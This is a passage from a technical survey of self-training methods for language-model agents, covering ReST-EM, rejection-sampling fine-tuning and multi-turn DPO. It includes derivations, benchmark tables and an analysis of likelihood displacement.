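Thresholds still matter when the verifier gives partial credit, as WebShop's does. Suppose a shopping agent makes a purchase worth 0.5 and one worth 1 equally often. Reward weighting without a threshold changes the ratio of worse to better purchases from 1:1 to 1:2 after one exact round, 1:4 after two and 1:8 after three. A threshold above 0.5 removes the worse purchase immediately, but leaves no data for tasks on which the agent has never scored above 0.5.

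The other change is which model each round trains. ReST keeps fine-tuning the latest policy, whereas ReST-EM uses the latest policy only to generate samples and then fine-tunes the original base model on them. This limits how far the model can drift from its general abilities. Singh and colleagues compared the two options on programming problems with PaLM 2-S*, a coding version of Google's PaLM 2 model. Performance was similar on APPS, the benchmark they trained on. On HumanEval, a programming test outside the training data, restarting from the base model did substantially better.

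*B-STaR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also compared restarting with continuing from the last checkpoint, with mixed results. With Mistral-7B and a filter that checked only the final answer, continuing scored 42.8% on the GSM8K word problems and 24.2% on MATH, against 40.5% and 22.8% for restarting. With Llama-3.1-8B and a reward model added to the filter, restarting did better, scoring 60.2% and 28.2% against 55.3% and 27.2% for continuing. These tests use the kind of problem the models trained on, where Singh and colleagues also found little difference. The stronger argument for restarting is that it protects abilities outside the training tasks, which these scores don't measure.

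There are also practical arguments for and against restarting. Zeng and colleagues object that restarting each time does not scale when new data keep arriving. *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026) restarts in each of its seven rounds to stop biases from accumulating, but keeps the examples from all earlier rounds so the model does not lose what they contained. In *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025), a model that began self-training from an SFT checkpoint reached only 96% of the performance of one that began from the base model. In work on agents, *OpenWebVoyager* (2024) continues from the last checkpoint and mixes in the original demonstrations in each cycle. Mixing in the demonstrations may have part of the same effect as a restart, since both tie the new policy to something fixed.

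### What the PaLM 2 experiments found

Singh and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. In each round they sampled 32 solutions per mathematics problem (about 240,000 in total) and 64 per programming problem (about 150,000), at a temperature of 0.7. They kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem. Unlike ReST, their method did not add human-written solutions.

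The larger models gained at least as much as the smaller ones, whereas Yuan and colleagues had found that gains on GSM8K shrank with model size. On MATH, test accuracy rose by 5.94 percentage points for PaLM 2-S and 6.34 for the larger PaLM 2-L. On APPS, it rose by 5.6 points for PaLM 2-S* and 6.4 for PaLM 2-L. The differences between sizes are too small to establish a trend, but the larger models made these gains despite starting from higher scores. This may be because MATH and APPS are harder than GSM8K and left more room for improvement.

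The gains were largest on questions that the base model solved 25% to 75% of the time, roughly as one would expect from the arithmetic of sampling.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the model's own solutions are better training material than human ones, or just more plentiful. Using the roughly 5,000 MATH questions the model had solved at least once, they fine-tuned one copy of the model on one human-written solution per question and another on one randomly chosen model-written solution per question. The copy trained on model-written solutions did better. Using many solutions per question and several rounds of training improved the result further.

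Their explanation is that the model's own solutions are closer to what it would already write, so learning from them changes it less. That cannot be the whole explanation, because PaLM 2-S also learned more from PaLM 2-L's solutions than from human ones, even with one solution per question. With several PaLM 2-L solutions per question, it did better than when it trained on its own solutions. Model-written solutions may be easier for any model to learn from, perhaps because they spell out steps that people skip. The matched test also leaves out the roughly 2,500 questions that the model never solved. Only human solutions are available for those questions, and the experiment cannot show how much training on them would have helped.

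### Several rounds or one large one

Repeating the loop uses more samples, so a fair test must give a single round the same number. Singh and colleagues ran this test on MATH with PaLM 2-L. One round with three times the usual number of solutions reached 40.3%, while the ordinary procedure reached 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. The third-round model did better despite training on only about a third as much data, which suggests that better samples matter more than additional ones. But the gap is only 1.6 points. In another of their experiments, training on 4,000 questions gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000, which they attribute to chance variation between fine-tuning runs that they did not have the resources to measure.

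Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran a broader version of the same test in *Better, Faster*. They gave three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model about 1,000 worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and then trained each model on its own correct answers to the remaining questions. They drew 30 samples per question at once for RFT, and 10 per question in each of three rounds for ReST-EM. For comparison, they trained each model by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the whole training set. MedQA consists of medical examination questions.

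| Model and test | RFT, one round | ReST-EM, three rounds | SFT on all DeepSeek-R1 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.2% | 75.1% | 71.6% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.6% | 86.0% | 84.3% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 87.9% | 90.0% | 87.8% |
| 1.5B, MedQA | 42.4% | 45.5% | 46.6% |
| 3B, MedQA | 54.6% | 56.5% | 58.7% |
| 7B, MedQA | 64.9% | 65.3% | 74.0% |

Three rounds beat one in all six cases. ReST-EM averaged 67.2% accuracy after its first round, with 10 samples per question. RFT averaged 67.4% with 30 samples, so tripling the samples from the same policy added almost nothing. Two further rounds of 10 samples per question raised ReST-EM's average to 69.7%.

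Self-training beat the expert's solutions at every model size on GSM8K but at no size on MedQA, where the largest model fell almost 9 points short. These models probably already know most of what school arithmetic requires, whereas DeepSeek-R1's medical solutions may contain facts and reasoning that a small model would seldom produce by itself. The 7B model failed all 10 attempts on more than 500 of the MedQA training questions. These tests involve reasoning in a single piece of text, so they do not show whether the same ordering would hold in an agent's environment.

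### When more rounds stop helping

The improvement from each round tends to shrink. In the experiment of Zhong and colleagues, the average gains were 4.7, 1.9 and 0.7 points. Singh and colleagues found only small test gains on MATH after the first round, and on APPS the second round lowered both the APPS and the HumanEval scores. Accuracy on the training problems, however, kept rising linearly. This gap is the usual sign of overfitting, and APPS has less than a third as many training problems as MATH. Each round samples new solutions but reuses the same problems, so a held-out set of tasks is essential for deciding when to stop.

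Loss of variety is a second cause. When Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on MATH for nine short rounds, checking only final answers, the share of distinct equations in its correct solutions fell sharply. The chance of finding a correct solution among many samples rose at first, then fell back to near its level under plain SFT. A filter that also scored individual steps preserved more variety, as did raising the sampling temperature from 0.5 in the first round to about 1.1 later to offset the model's growing tendency to repeat itself. Their full method, which adjusts the temperature and the reward threshold automatically, scored 53.8% on GSM8K, against 46.8% for fixed settings with the same reward model. With Llama-3.1-8B the gap was smaller, at 61.6% against 59.7%.

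Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, examined whether repeated self-training teaches a model anything new or only makes it use what it knows more often. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote small text-editing programs from examples, and an exact interpreter verified them. The self-trained model solved more tasks than the base model when both had 8 attempts, but with 64 attempts the base model solved more in all four independent training runs. By that measure, the training made the model favour solutions it could already find and made some others rarer.

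Singh and colleagues found no such crossing. Their fine-tuned PaLM 2-L beat the base model at every number of samples they tried, although its lead was usually largest with one sample. Their experiments used a far larger model and different problems, which may explain the conflict, or a crossing might appear only with more samples than they tested. The conflict matters for agents that can make several attempts and submit the best one, because they benefit from the variety that repeated training may remove.

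*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) analyses a theoretical parallel in which linear regression models are repeatedly trained on their own predictions. Each round averages out some noise but also loses some of the true signal, so the error first falls and then rises. That setting has no verifier. A verifier keeps wrong answers out of the training data, but it does not stop rare correct ones from dropping out.

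*Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports two rounds of RFT on a speaking, tool-using agent. Each round took four attempts per training scenario and kept those that passed every automatic check on the answer, format and tool use. Both rounds improved on the starting agent. From the first round to the second, the main checkpoint's score fell from 72.0% to 70.0% in one mode of operation and rose from 63.5% to 68.5% in the other. With 200 test scenarios, the margins of error are about 6 points either way, so the second round might have helped, hurt or done nothing.

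### ReST meets ReAct: a search agent with a model as judge

Aksitov, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2023), in *ReST Meets ReAct*, applied the loop to an agent that answers questions by searching the web. The agent decides whether it needs more information, searches, summarises the results and repeats, then drafts an answer and checks it twice. They started by giving PaLM 2-L only written instructions and examples and having it work through 2,000 questions.

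Their filter compared candidates for each step, whereas RFT checks the final answer. The agent generated several candidates for a step and continued with the one to which it assigned the highest probability. Afterwards, another version of PaLM 2-L, tuned to follow instructions, ranked the candidates, and the top-ranked one became the training target. They kept trajectories that ended in a wrong answer, so a good search query could enter the training data even if the agent later misread the results. The drawback is that the ranking did not depend on whether the agent succeeded at the task.

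The fine-tuned PaLM 2-L then generated 8,000 new trajectories on the same questions for a second round. In both rounds, Aksitov and colleagues also trained two smaller models, PaLM 2-S and PaLM 2-XS, on the large model's trajectories. The scores below are accuracies on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each require two pieces of information. A model graded the answers, and each score is an average over ten runs.

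| Training data | PaLM 2-L (self-improvement) | PaLM 2-S (distillation) | PaLM 2-XS (distillation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, instructions only | 70.3% | – | – |
| First round | 74.0% | 61.9% | 54.4% |
| Second round | 76.1% | 69.7% | 65.9% |

Only the PaLM 2-L column measures self-improvement, and it shows a gain of 5.8 points over two rounds. The smaller models generated none of the training data and learned by imitating an expert's trajectories. Their steep improvement between the rounds shows that those trajectories had become better training data. The paper's most striking result, that a model with about a hundredth of the parameters came close to the original agent, therefore comes from distillation.

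Human graders broadly confirmed the self-improvement. On Bamboogle, they scored PaLM 2-L at 68.8% before training and 74.4% after the second round. On a new set of 100 questions not used in development, its score rose from 68% to 74%. The gains were seven questions on the first set and six on the second, from a single run each. Both distilled models scored only 63% on the new questions, 5 points below PaLM 2-L before training.

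The second round also had four times as many trajectories as the first, so part of its advantage could come from quantity. Aksitov and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2-XS. With the number of trajectories held at 2,000, switching from first-round to second-round data raised accuracy from 54.4% to 63.4%. Quadrupling the second-round data added only 2.5 points more. This agrees with the mathematics results, in which samples from a better policy helped more than extra samples from the old one. It does not show how much of PaLM 2-L's own 2.1-point gain in the second round came from better data and how much from more data.

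Removing bad steps by hand did not help. In a pilot with 500 trajectories, people deleted about 30% of the training examples for faults such as useless queries or empty thoughts. PaLM 2-XS scored 44.7% after training on the rest and 47.2% after training on the full set, a difference within the spread between runs. Aksitov and colleagues suggest that the smaller dataset made the format harder to learn, and that the faulty steps were not fully removed because they still appeared in the history that the agent reads before each later step.

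## Direct preference optimisation on pairs of good and bad trajectories

DPO trains the model to favour a success over a failure at the same task, so it can learn from failed attempts, which are most of what an agent produces on hard tasks. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) developed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* for human judgements of single replies, such as summaries and chat responses. With agents, a verifier can replace the human judge, but trajectories with many turns add complications.

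### From a reward to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from an objective that rewards success and charges the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model from which training starts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[r(\tau)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The number $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence. This objective has an exact solution. Define

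$$\pi^*(\tau \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(\tau)/\beta\big),$$

where the normalising term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this definition turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$ and the divergence cannot be negative, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself.

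With a 0/1 reward, $\pi^*$ multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time would solve it 54% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.9% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\pi^*$ approaches the target of RFT, which is the sampling policy with its failures removed.

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible trajectory. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this by solving for the reward:

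$$r(\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

They combine this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons. It assumes that a judge prefers attempt $\tau^+$ to attempt $\tau^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(\tau^+) - r(\tau^-))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both attempts are at the same task, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels in the difference. Putting the trained policy in place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the probability of the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss:

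$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\tau^+,\tau^-)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Training needs only the pairs and the two models' probabilities for them, with no separate reward model and no further sampling.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes a judge that sometimes prefers the worse trajectory. With a reward gap of 1, this judge would choose the success only 73% of the time, whereas a verifier chooses it every time. When the labels always favour the success, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap between the two log-ratios becomes. The learning rate and the number of training steps therefore join $\beta$ in limiting how far the policy moves from the reference model.

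### What one update does to a pair

Write $\hat r_\theta(\tau) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau\mid x)\big)$ for the reward that the model implicitly assigns to an attempt. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(\tau^-) - \hat r_\theta(\tau^+)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau^+\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau^-\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

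Each update pushes the probability of the success up and that of the failure down, although the success can still lose probability as long as the failure loses more. The factor in front sets the weight of the pair. It starts at 0.5 because the model and the reference are then identical. If the success leads by 2 in implicit reward, the weight falls to 0.12, and if it trails by 2, the weight rises to 0.88. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore count for more than those it already ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

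"Correctly" here means relative to the reference model. If a success was a thousand times less probable than the failure before training and is a hundred times less probable afterwards, the pair counts as correctly ranked, even though the agent would still nearly always fail.

On a single task, with pairs sampled from the current policy, the first DPO update points on average in the same direction as the first RFT update, even though DPO also uses failures. If the success rate is $p$, the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ is $\nabla p/p$ over successes and $-\nabla p/(1-p)$ over failures, so the bracket in the gradient averages $\nabla p/(p(1-p))$, which is also the direction of the policy gradient. Differences between the methods come from the particular attempts sampled and from later updates. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) observed one such difference on school mathematics in *Iterative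 Reasoning Preference Optimization*. When they ran SFT on correct solutions only, the probability of incorrect solutions rose almost as much as that of correct ones, presumably because right and wrong answers to the same question share most of their wording. Adding the DPO loss lowered the probability of incorrect solutions, while the probability of correct ones still rose.

### Trajectories with many turns

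For a whole trajectory, the environment's responses again drop out, and the log-ratio is a sum over the agent's actions:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau\mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The DPO loss should include only tokens that the agent wrote. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, using agents that solve problems by writing Python code and reading its output over up to six turns. They trained four models by DPO over several rounds, with and without the interpreter's messages in the loss. The scores below are accuracies on GSM8K and MATH.

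| Model | SFT | RFT | DPO, observations counted | DPO, observations masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1 7B | 77.5% / 46.1% | 79.2% / 47.3% | 81.7% / 48.9% | 83.9% / 51.2% |
| CodeGemma-1.1 7B | 77.3% / 46.4% | 78.8% / 48.4% | 79.1% / 48.9% | 81.5% / 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8% / 42.7% | 79.8% / 43.7% | 79.8% / 45.1% | 82.3% / 47.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 84.1% / 51.0% | 84.2% / 52.6% | 85.2% / 53.1% | 86.3% / 54.5% |

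Masking helped in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the long, strange error messages that faulty code can return, which a model trained without masking has to learn to predict. Masking seems to matter more here than in the SFT experiments on command-line agents, where it made almost no difference by itself. That may be because an unmasked DPO loss rewards the model for assigning high probability to one set of messages and low probability to another, although the agent writes neither.

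Trajectories of unequal length are harder to deal with. Every action adds a term to the sum, so a long trajectory usually influences the loss more than a short one. Failures are often long because a stuck agent repeats itself. If a success took 5 actions and a failure took 40, most of the terms lower the probability of actions from the failure, including sensible early ones.

A random environment causes a different problem. Let $V(s)$ be the best value of the penalised objective that an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards. Xiong and colleagues show that the reward of a whole trajectory is then

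$$r(\tau) = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + V(x) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big(V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\big]\Big).$$

The term $V(x)$ takes the place of $\beta \log Z(x)$ and cancels between two attempts at the same task. The last sum measures how much better each observation turned out than expected. If the same action in the same state always produces the same observation, as when running most code, this sum is zero and the DPO loss is exact.

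Otherwise, the loss rewards or penalises the agent for luck. Suppose one attempt uses the right website and fails because the site times out, while another uses a worse site and happens to succeed. Training on this pair makes the agent prefer the worse site. The bias grows with the variance of the environment's responses. Xiong and colleagues suggest training a second network to estimate $V$ and correcting the loss with it, but that would bring back much of the machinery that DPO was meant to remove. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses this more complex approach for conversations with an unpredictable partner, comparing whole conversations and learning a function that estimates the long-term consequences of each action.

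### DMPO

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly, in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, that ordinary DPO's normalising term cannot cancel over many turns, because each state has its own term and two trajectories pass through different states. The derivation by Xiong and colleagues suggests that this claim is too strong. In a deterministic environment, each later state's term is added once and subtracted once along the trajectory, so only the term for the shared starting state remains. The objection holds when observations are random.

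Shi and colleagues' remedy, DMPO, changes the penalty. The usual penalty compares the two policies' choices in each state. DMPO compares how often the policies reach each combination of state and action, with later turns discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. This comparison has a single normalising constant for all states. Because the constant enters once per turn, it still fails to cancel between trajectories of different lengths, so they also divide each trajectory's total by its discounted length. The result is the DPO loss with a weight on each action, which for the $t$-th of $T$ actions, counting from zero, is

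$$\phi(t,T) = \gamma^t\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

Early actions get more weight because every later state depends on them. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and five turns, the weights are about 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, only the first action counts. The weights reduce the effect of trajectory length but don't remove it. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a trajectory of 20 turns has 2.6 times the total weight of one with 5 turns, compared with 4 times if all turns had equal weight.

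To test DMPO, Shi and colleagues paired expert successes with failures that included repeated actions and meaningless words. DMPO beat ordinary DPO in eight of ten comparisons, which covered two base models on WebShop, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld. It won by at most 0.025 in average reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and its largest loss was 0.041. Its advantage was clearer in robustness to the length of the failures. When they sorted the pairs into three equal groups by the length of the failure, DPO's score on ScienceWorld fell quickly as the failures got longer, while DMPO's stayed fairly stable.

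Cleaning the data helped more than changing the loss. With Llama-2-7B, replacing DPO with DMPO raised the score on familiar ScienceWorld tasks from 0.601 to 0.619, and removing the noisy failures then raised it to 0.724. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that DMPO is an approximation. Because a state contains the whole history that led to it, a policy is limited in how freely it can choose the states it reaches, so the ideal solution in their derivation may not exist.

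### Three ways to build a pair

Shi and colleagues, following Song and colleagues' method ETO, use an expert's success as the preferred trajectory and the agent's own failure as the rejected one. This works even on tasks that the agent never solves. However, because the two trajectories come from different sources, the model can reduce the loss partly by learning to tell the expert's style from its own. *DCRM* (2025) sorts preference datasets by whether both responses come from the same source.

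Chen and Yuille (2026) offer some evidence in *Agentic-DPO* that the style of actions affects what an agent learns from preference pairs. They pair an expert's action with the agent's own wrong action in the same state, discard wrong actions that differ only in formatting, and present each pair in several formats. Without the varied formats, the score of a 2-billion-parameter tool-using agent fell from 90.9% to 88.0% on ordinary tasks, but from 85.5% to 76.6% on versions with changes such as renamed tools. Part of what the agent learned was apparently tied to the surface form of the actions.

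When the agent's own successes are paired with its own failures, the two trajectories no longer differ in source. This requires at least one success and one failure. If the verifier mistakenly accepts a lucky success, that trajectory becomes the preferred example. Xiong and colleagues therefore removed solutions in which the code failed but the model ignored the error and still gave the right answer.

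With graded rewards, developers can pair the best attempts with the worst. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains an agent for long web-research tasks, pairs each of the two highest-scoring attempts at a task with each of the two lowest-scoring. It keeps the pairs in which the preferred attempt scored higher, about 21,000 in total. Grading lets a task contribute even if the agent never fully succeeds. On WebShop, the hair-treatment purchase that scored 0.5 would be rejected when paired with a perfect purchase and preferred when paired with one that scored 0. The second pairing teaches the agent to buy roughly the right thing, but it also reinforces the decision to skip the product options.

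### How many tasks yield a pair

If an agent solves a task with probability $p$, all $N$ attempts succeed with probability $p^N$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of getting both outcomes is therefore

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N.$$

A pair that uses an expert's success needs only one failure, which has probability $1-p^N$. If developers pair every success with every failure, a task yields $N(N-1)p(1-p)$ pairs on average. For eight attempts, this gives:

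| Success rate | Own success and own failure | At least one failure, for pairing with an expert | Average number of own pairs, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 15% | over 99.9% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 99.6% | 14 |
| 0.9 | 57% | 57% | 5.0 |

RFT collects most of its data from tasks the agent nearly always solves, whereas pairs of the agent's own trajectories come mostly from tasks of medium difficulty. DPO on these pairs is no better than RFT at finding a first success on hard tasks. Expert demonstrations supply successes on those tasks, so the choice between using the agent's own pairs and pairs with expert demonstrations depends partly on how many training tasks the agent still can't solve.

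Real tasks vary widely in difficulty, which lowers the yield. In the first round of Xiong and colleagues' experiment, 47% of attempts were correct. Six attempts per problem covered only 60% of the problems, but would have covered nearly all of them if every problem had been equally hard. Twelve attempts covered 83% and thirty covered 92.5%. Going from six to twelve attempts raised the final accuracy on MATH from 49.2% to 51.2%, but using thirty didn't raise it further.

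As an agent improves, it produces fewer failures to use in pairs. Pang and colleagues drew 30 samples for every question in ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and got about 20,000 pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third. They raised the sampling temperature in later rounds to produce more mistakes. A mistake that appears only at a high temperature may be rare in normal use, so these extra pairs are probably less useful.

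### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization and the added likelihood term

The experiment of Pang and colleagues was an early demonstration that repeated DPO on a model's own successes and failures could improve reasoning, where earlier versions had brought little. In each round, they sampled solutions from the current model, paired correct ones with incorrect ones, and trained the model with the previous round's version as the reference. If the model never solved a GSM8K problem, they used the human-written solution as the preferred one. They also added the SFT loss on the preferred solution, divided by its length:

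$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(\tau^+\mid x)}{|\tau^+|}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the value they chose, this is close to running DPO and RFT at once. The table compares the starting model, Llama-2-70B-chat, with the same model after one round of training.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on preferred solutions only | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
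| DPO only | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

DPO alone did worse than simple imitation on both mathematics tests. Running SFT before DPO did not fix this, scoring 60.3% on GSM8K and 10.5% on MATH, so the likelihood term had to be present during the preference training. Further rounds of training raised GSM8K accuracy to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. Doubling the number of pairs in a single round reached only 74.8%. As in the ReST-EM experiments, generating new samples worked better than adding more of the old ones.

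Later experiments show that the likelihood term is not always necessary. When Xiong and colleagues added it to their fully fine-tuned Gemma agent, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.7% on GSM8K and from 51.2% to 49.5% on MATH. When they started from a model with only 100 steps of SFT, the term helped, raising the first round's scores from 57.8% to 61.0% on GSM8K and from 27.9% to 30.1% on MATH. Pang and colleagues had also started from a general chat model without SFT on the task, which may explain their result. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) saw no benefit from the term when they refreshed the pairs often, and in their runs the probability of the preferred solutions had not fallen much in the first place.

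### Offline, refreshed and on-policy pairs

Offline DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, which goes out of date as the policy changes. Developers can refresh the pairs periodically or, in fully on-policy training, sample new ones from the current model for every update. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts pairs from a recent checkpoint as "on-policy". It generates one batch before training to avoid calling a judge throughout.

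Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and measured the effect of changing how often they updated the model that generated the pairs with the latest weights.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| DPO, never refreshed | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
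| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Refreshing every 100 updates was enough to get the whole gain, and the differences between the last four rows are mostly within the margin of error. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped roughly half the problems because their samples were all right or all wrong. Using every combination of right and wrong samples worked no better than using one random pair. They point out that occasional refreshing would suit agents, since training could continue while slow attempts finish, but they did not test it on agents.

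Frequent refreshing has its own risks. In the same experiments, keeping the original reference model made responses more likely to collapse in length and lose accuracy. By contrast, *AIPO* (2024) found that on general instructions, more rounds with the same total data improved performance but made responses excessively long.

Refreshing also helps only if the model can already produce useful pairs. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, compared training on a model's own responses with training on a standard dataset of other models' responses on chat tasks. Llama-3's win rate rose by 9.5 points with its own pairs and by 3.1 with the dataset. Zephyr, a weaker model, gained 5.6 points from its own pairs and 12.7 from the dataset, while the small model Phi-2 became slightly worse when trained on its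 own pairs. After one round on the dataset, however, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own pairs and only 3.0 from more of the dataset. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples from outside and later does better with its own. In an extreme case, Chen and Yuille's method for tool-using agents scored 0% without initial SFT, because the agents' outputs drifted into forms that the software could not read.

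Pairs from another model are a poor substitute for a model's own once it is past that stage. *CroCo* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on pairs from a 3-billion-parameter one, using tasks in several languages. The gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero, whereas the model's own pairs had improved it in 10 of 14 settings. *CroCo* attributes this to the source of the pairs rather than their quality, although the model that generated them was also much smaller.

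Including some attempts from an older model can even help. Xiong and colleagues took 20 attempts per problem from the current tool-using model and 10 from the previous round's, and reached 51.2% on MATH, against 49.5% with current attempts only. The older attempts seem to have kept the pairs varied. The penalty also helps preserve variety over several rounds. The smallest $\beta$ they tried, 0.01, gave the largest gain in the first round, but the model then lost variety and finished behind one trained with 0.1. Updating the reference model each round also worked better than keeping the SFT model as the reference, which gave only 79.9% on GSM8K. With more than 16 attempts per problem, though, the trained models solved no more problems than the SFT model, so here too training mostly made existing solutions easier to find.

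Chen and Yuille trained agents in tool-use environments and varied how many times they replaced the agent's wrong actions with new wrong ones. Their 9-billion-parameter agent scored best with a single set of wrong actions, while the 2-billion-parameter agent improved over several replacements before it began to overfit. All the states come from expert trajectories, so each replacement gives the agent new mistakes to compare but no states that the expert did not visit.

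## How training against bad examples can lower the probability of good ones

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can improve while successful attempts become less likely. Suppose that during training the log-probability of a success falls from −10 to −12 and that of a failure falls from −11 to −18. With the starting model as the reference and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss starts at $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ and ends at

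$$-\log\sigma\big(0.1\,[(-12+10)-(-18+11)]\big) = -\log\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.474.$$

Training raised the success from 2.7 times as likely as the failure to about 400 times as likely, but the agent now produces this success about one-seventh as often. The loss would have been the same if the success had risen to −8 and the failure had fallen to −14.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They defined it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the preference loss improves. Other teams had already noticed the fall, but had mostly blamed complications such as limited model capacity or the SFT stage before DPO.

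### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so any probability that the preferred and rejected trajectories lose between them must go to others, some of which may be just as good as the preferred one. For example, a shopping agent might make the same purchase after a slightly different search. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on a pair also raised the probability of reworded versions of the preferred response. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

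Lost probability can also shift to the action the model already takes most often. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. A gradient step that lowers the log-probability of one action raises the logit of every other action in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of these gains most. The table shows one such step, of size 1, in a state with four possible actions.

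| Action | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's usual action | 80% | 89% |
| A useful alternative | 15% | 8.7% |
| Another action | 4% | 2.1% |
| The rejected action | 1% | 0.2% |

The useful alternative lost almost half its probability, although nothing in the data counted against it. The effect is stronger when the rejected action is already improbable. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, likewise traces the problem to "easy negatives", rejected outputs that the model was already unlikely to produce.

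DPO also pushes the preferred response up. If the preferred and rejected actions belonged to the same state and every action had its own freely adjustable logit, the two pushes would cancel for all other actions, and the preferred action would always become more likely. Neither condition holds in practice. Once a success and a failure diverge, the agent is in different states, and no upward push offsets the downward push on the failure's later actions. The model also uses the same parameters in all states, so a change made in one state affects the others.

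Some researchers have concluded that the fall is unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises their argument, which rests on the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \le 0.$$

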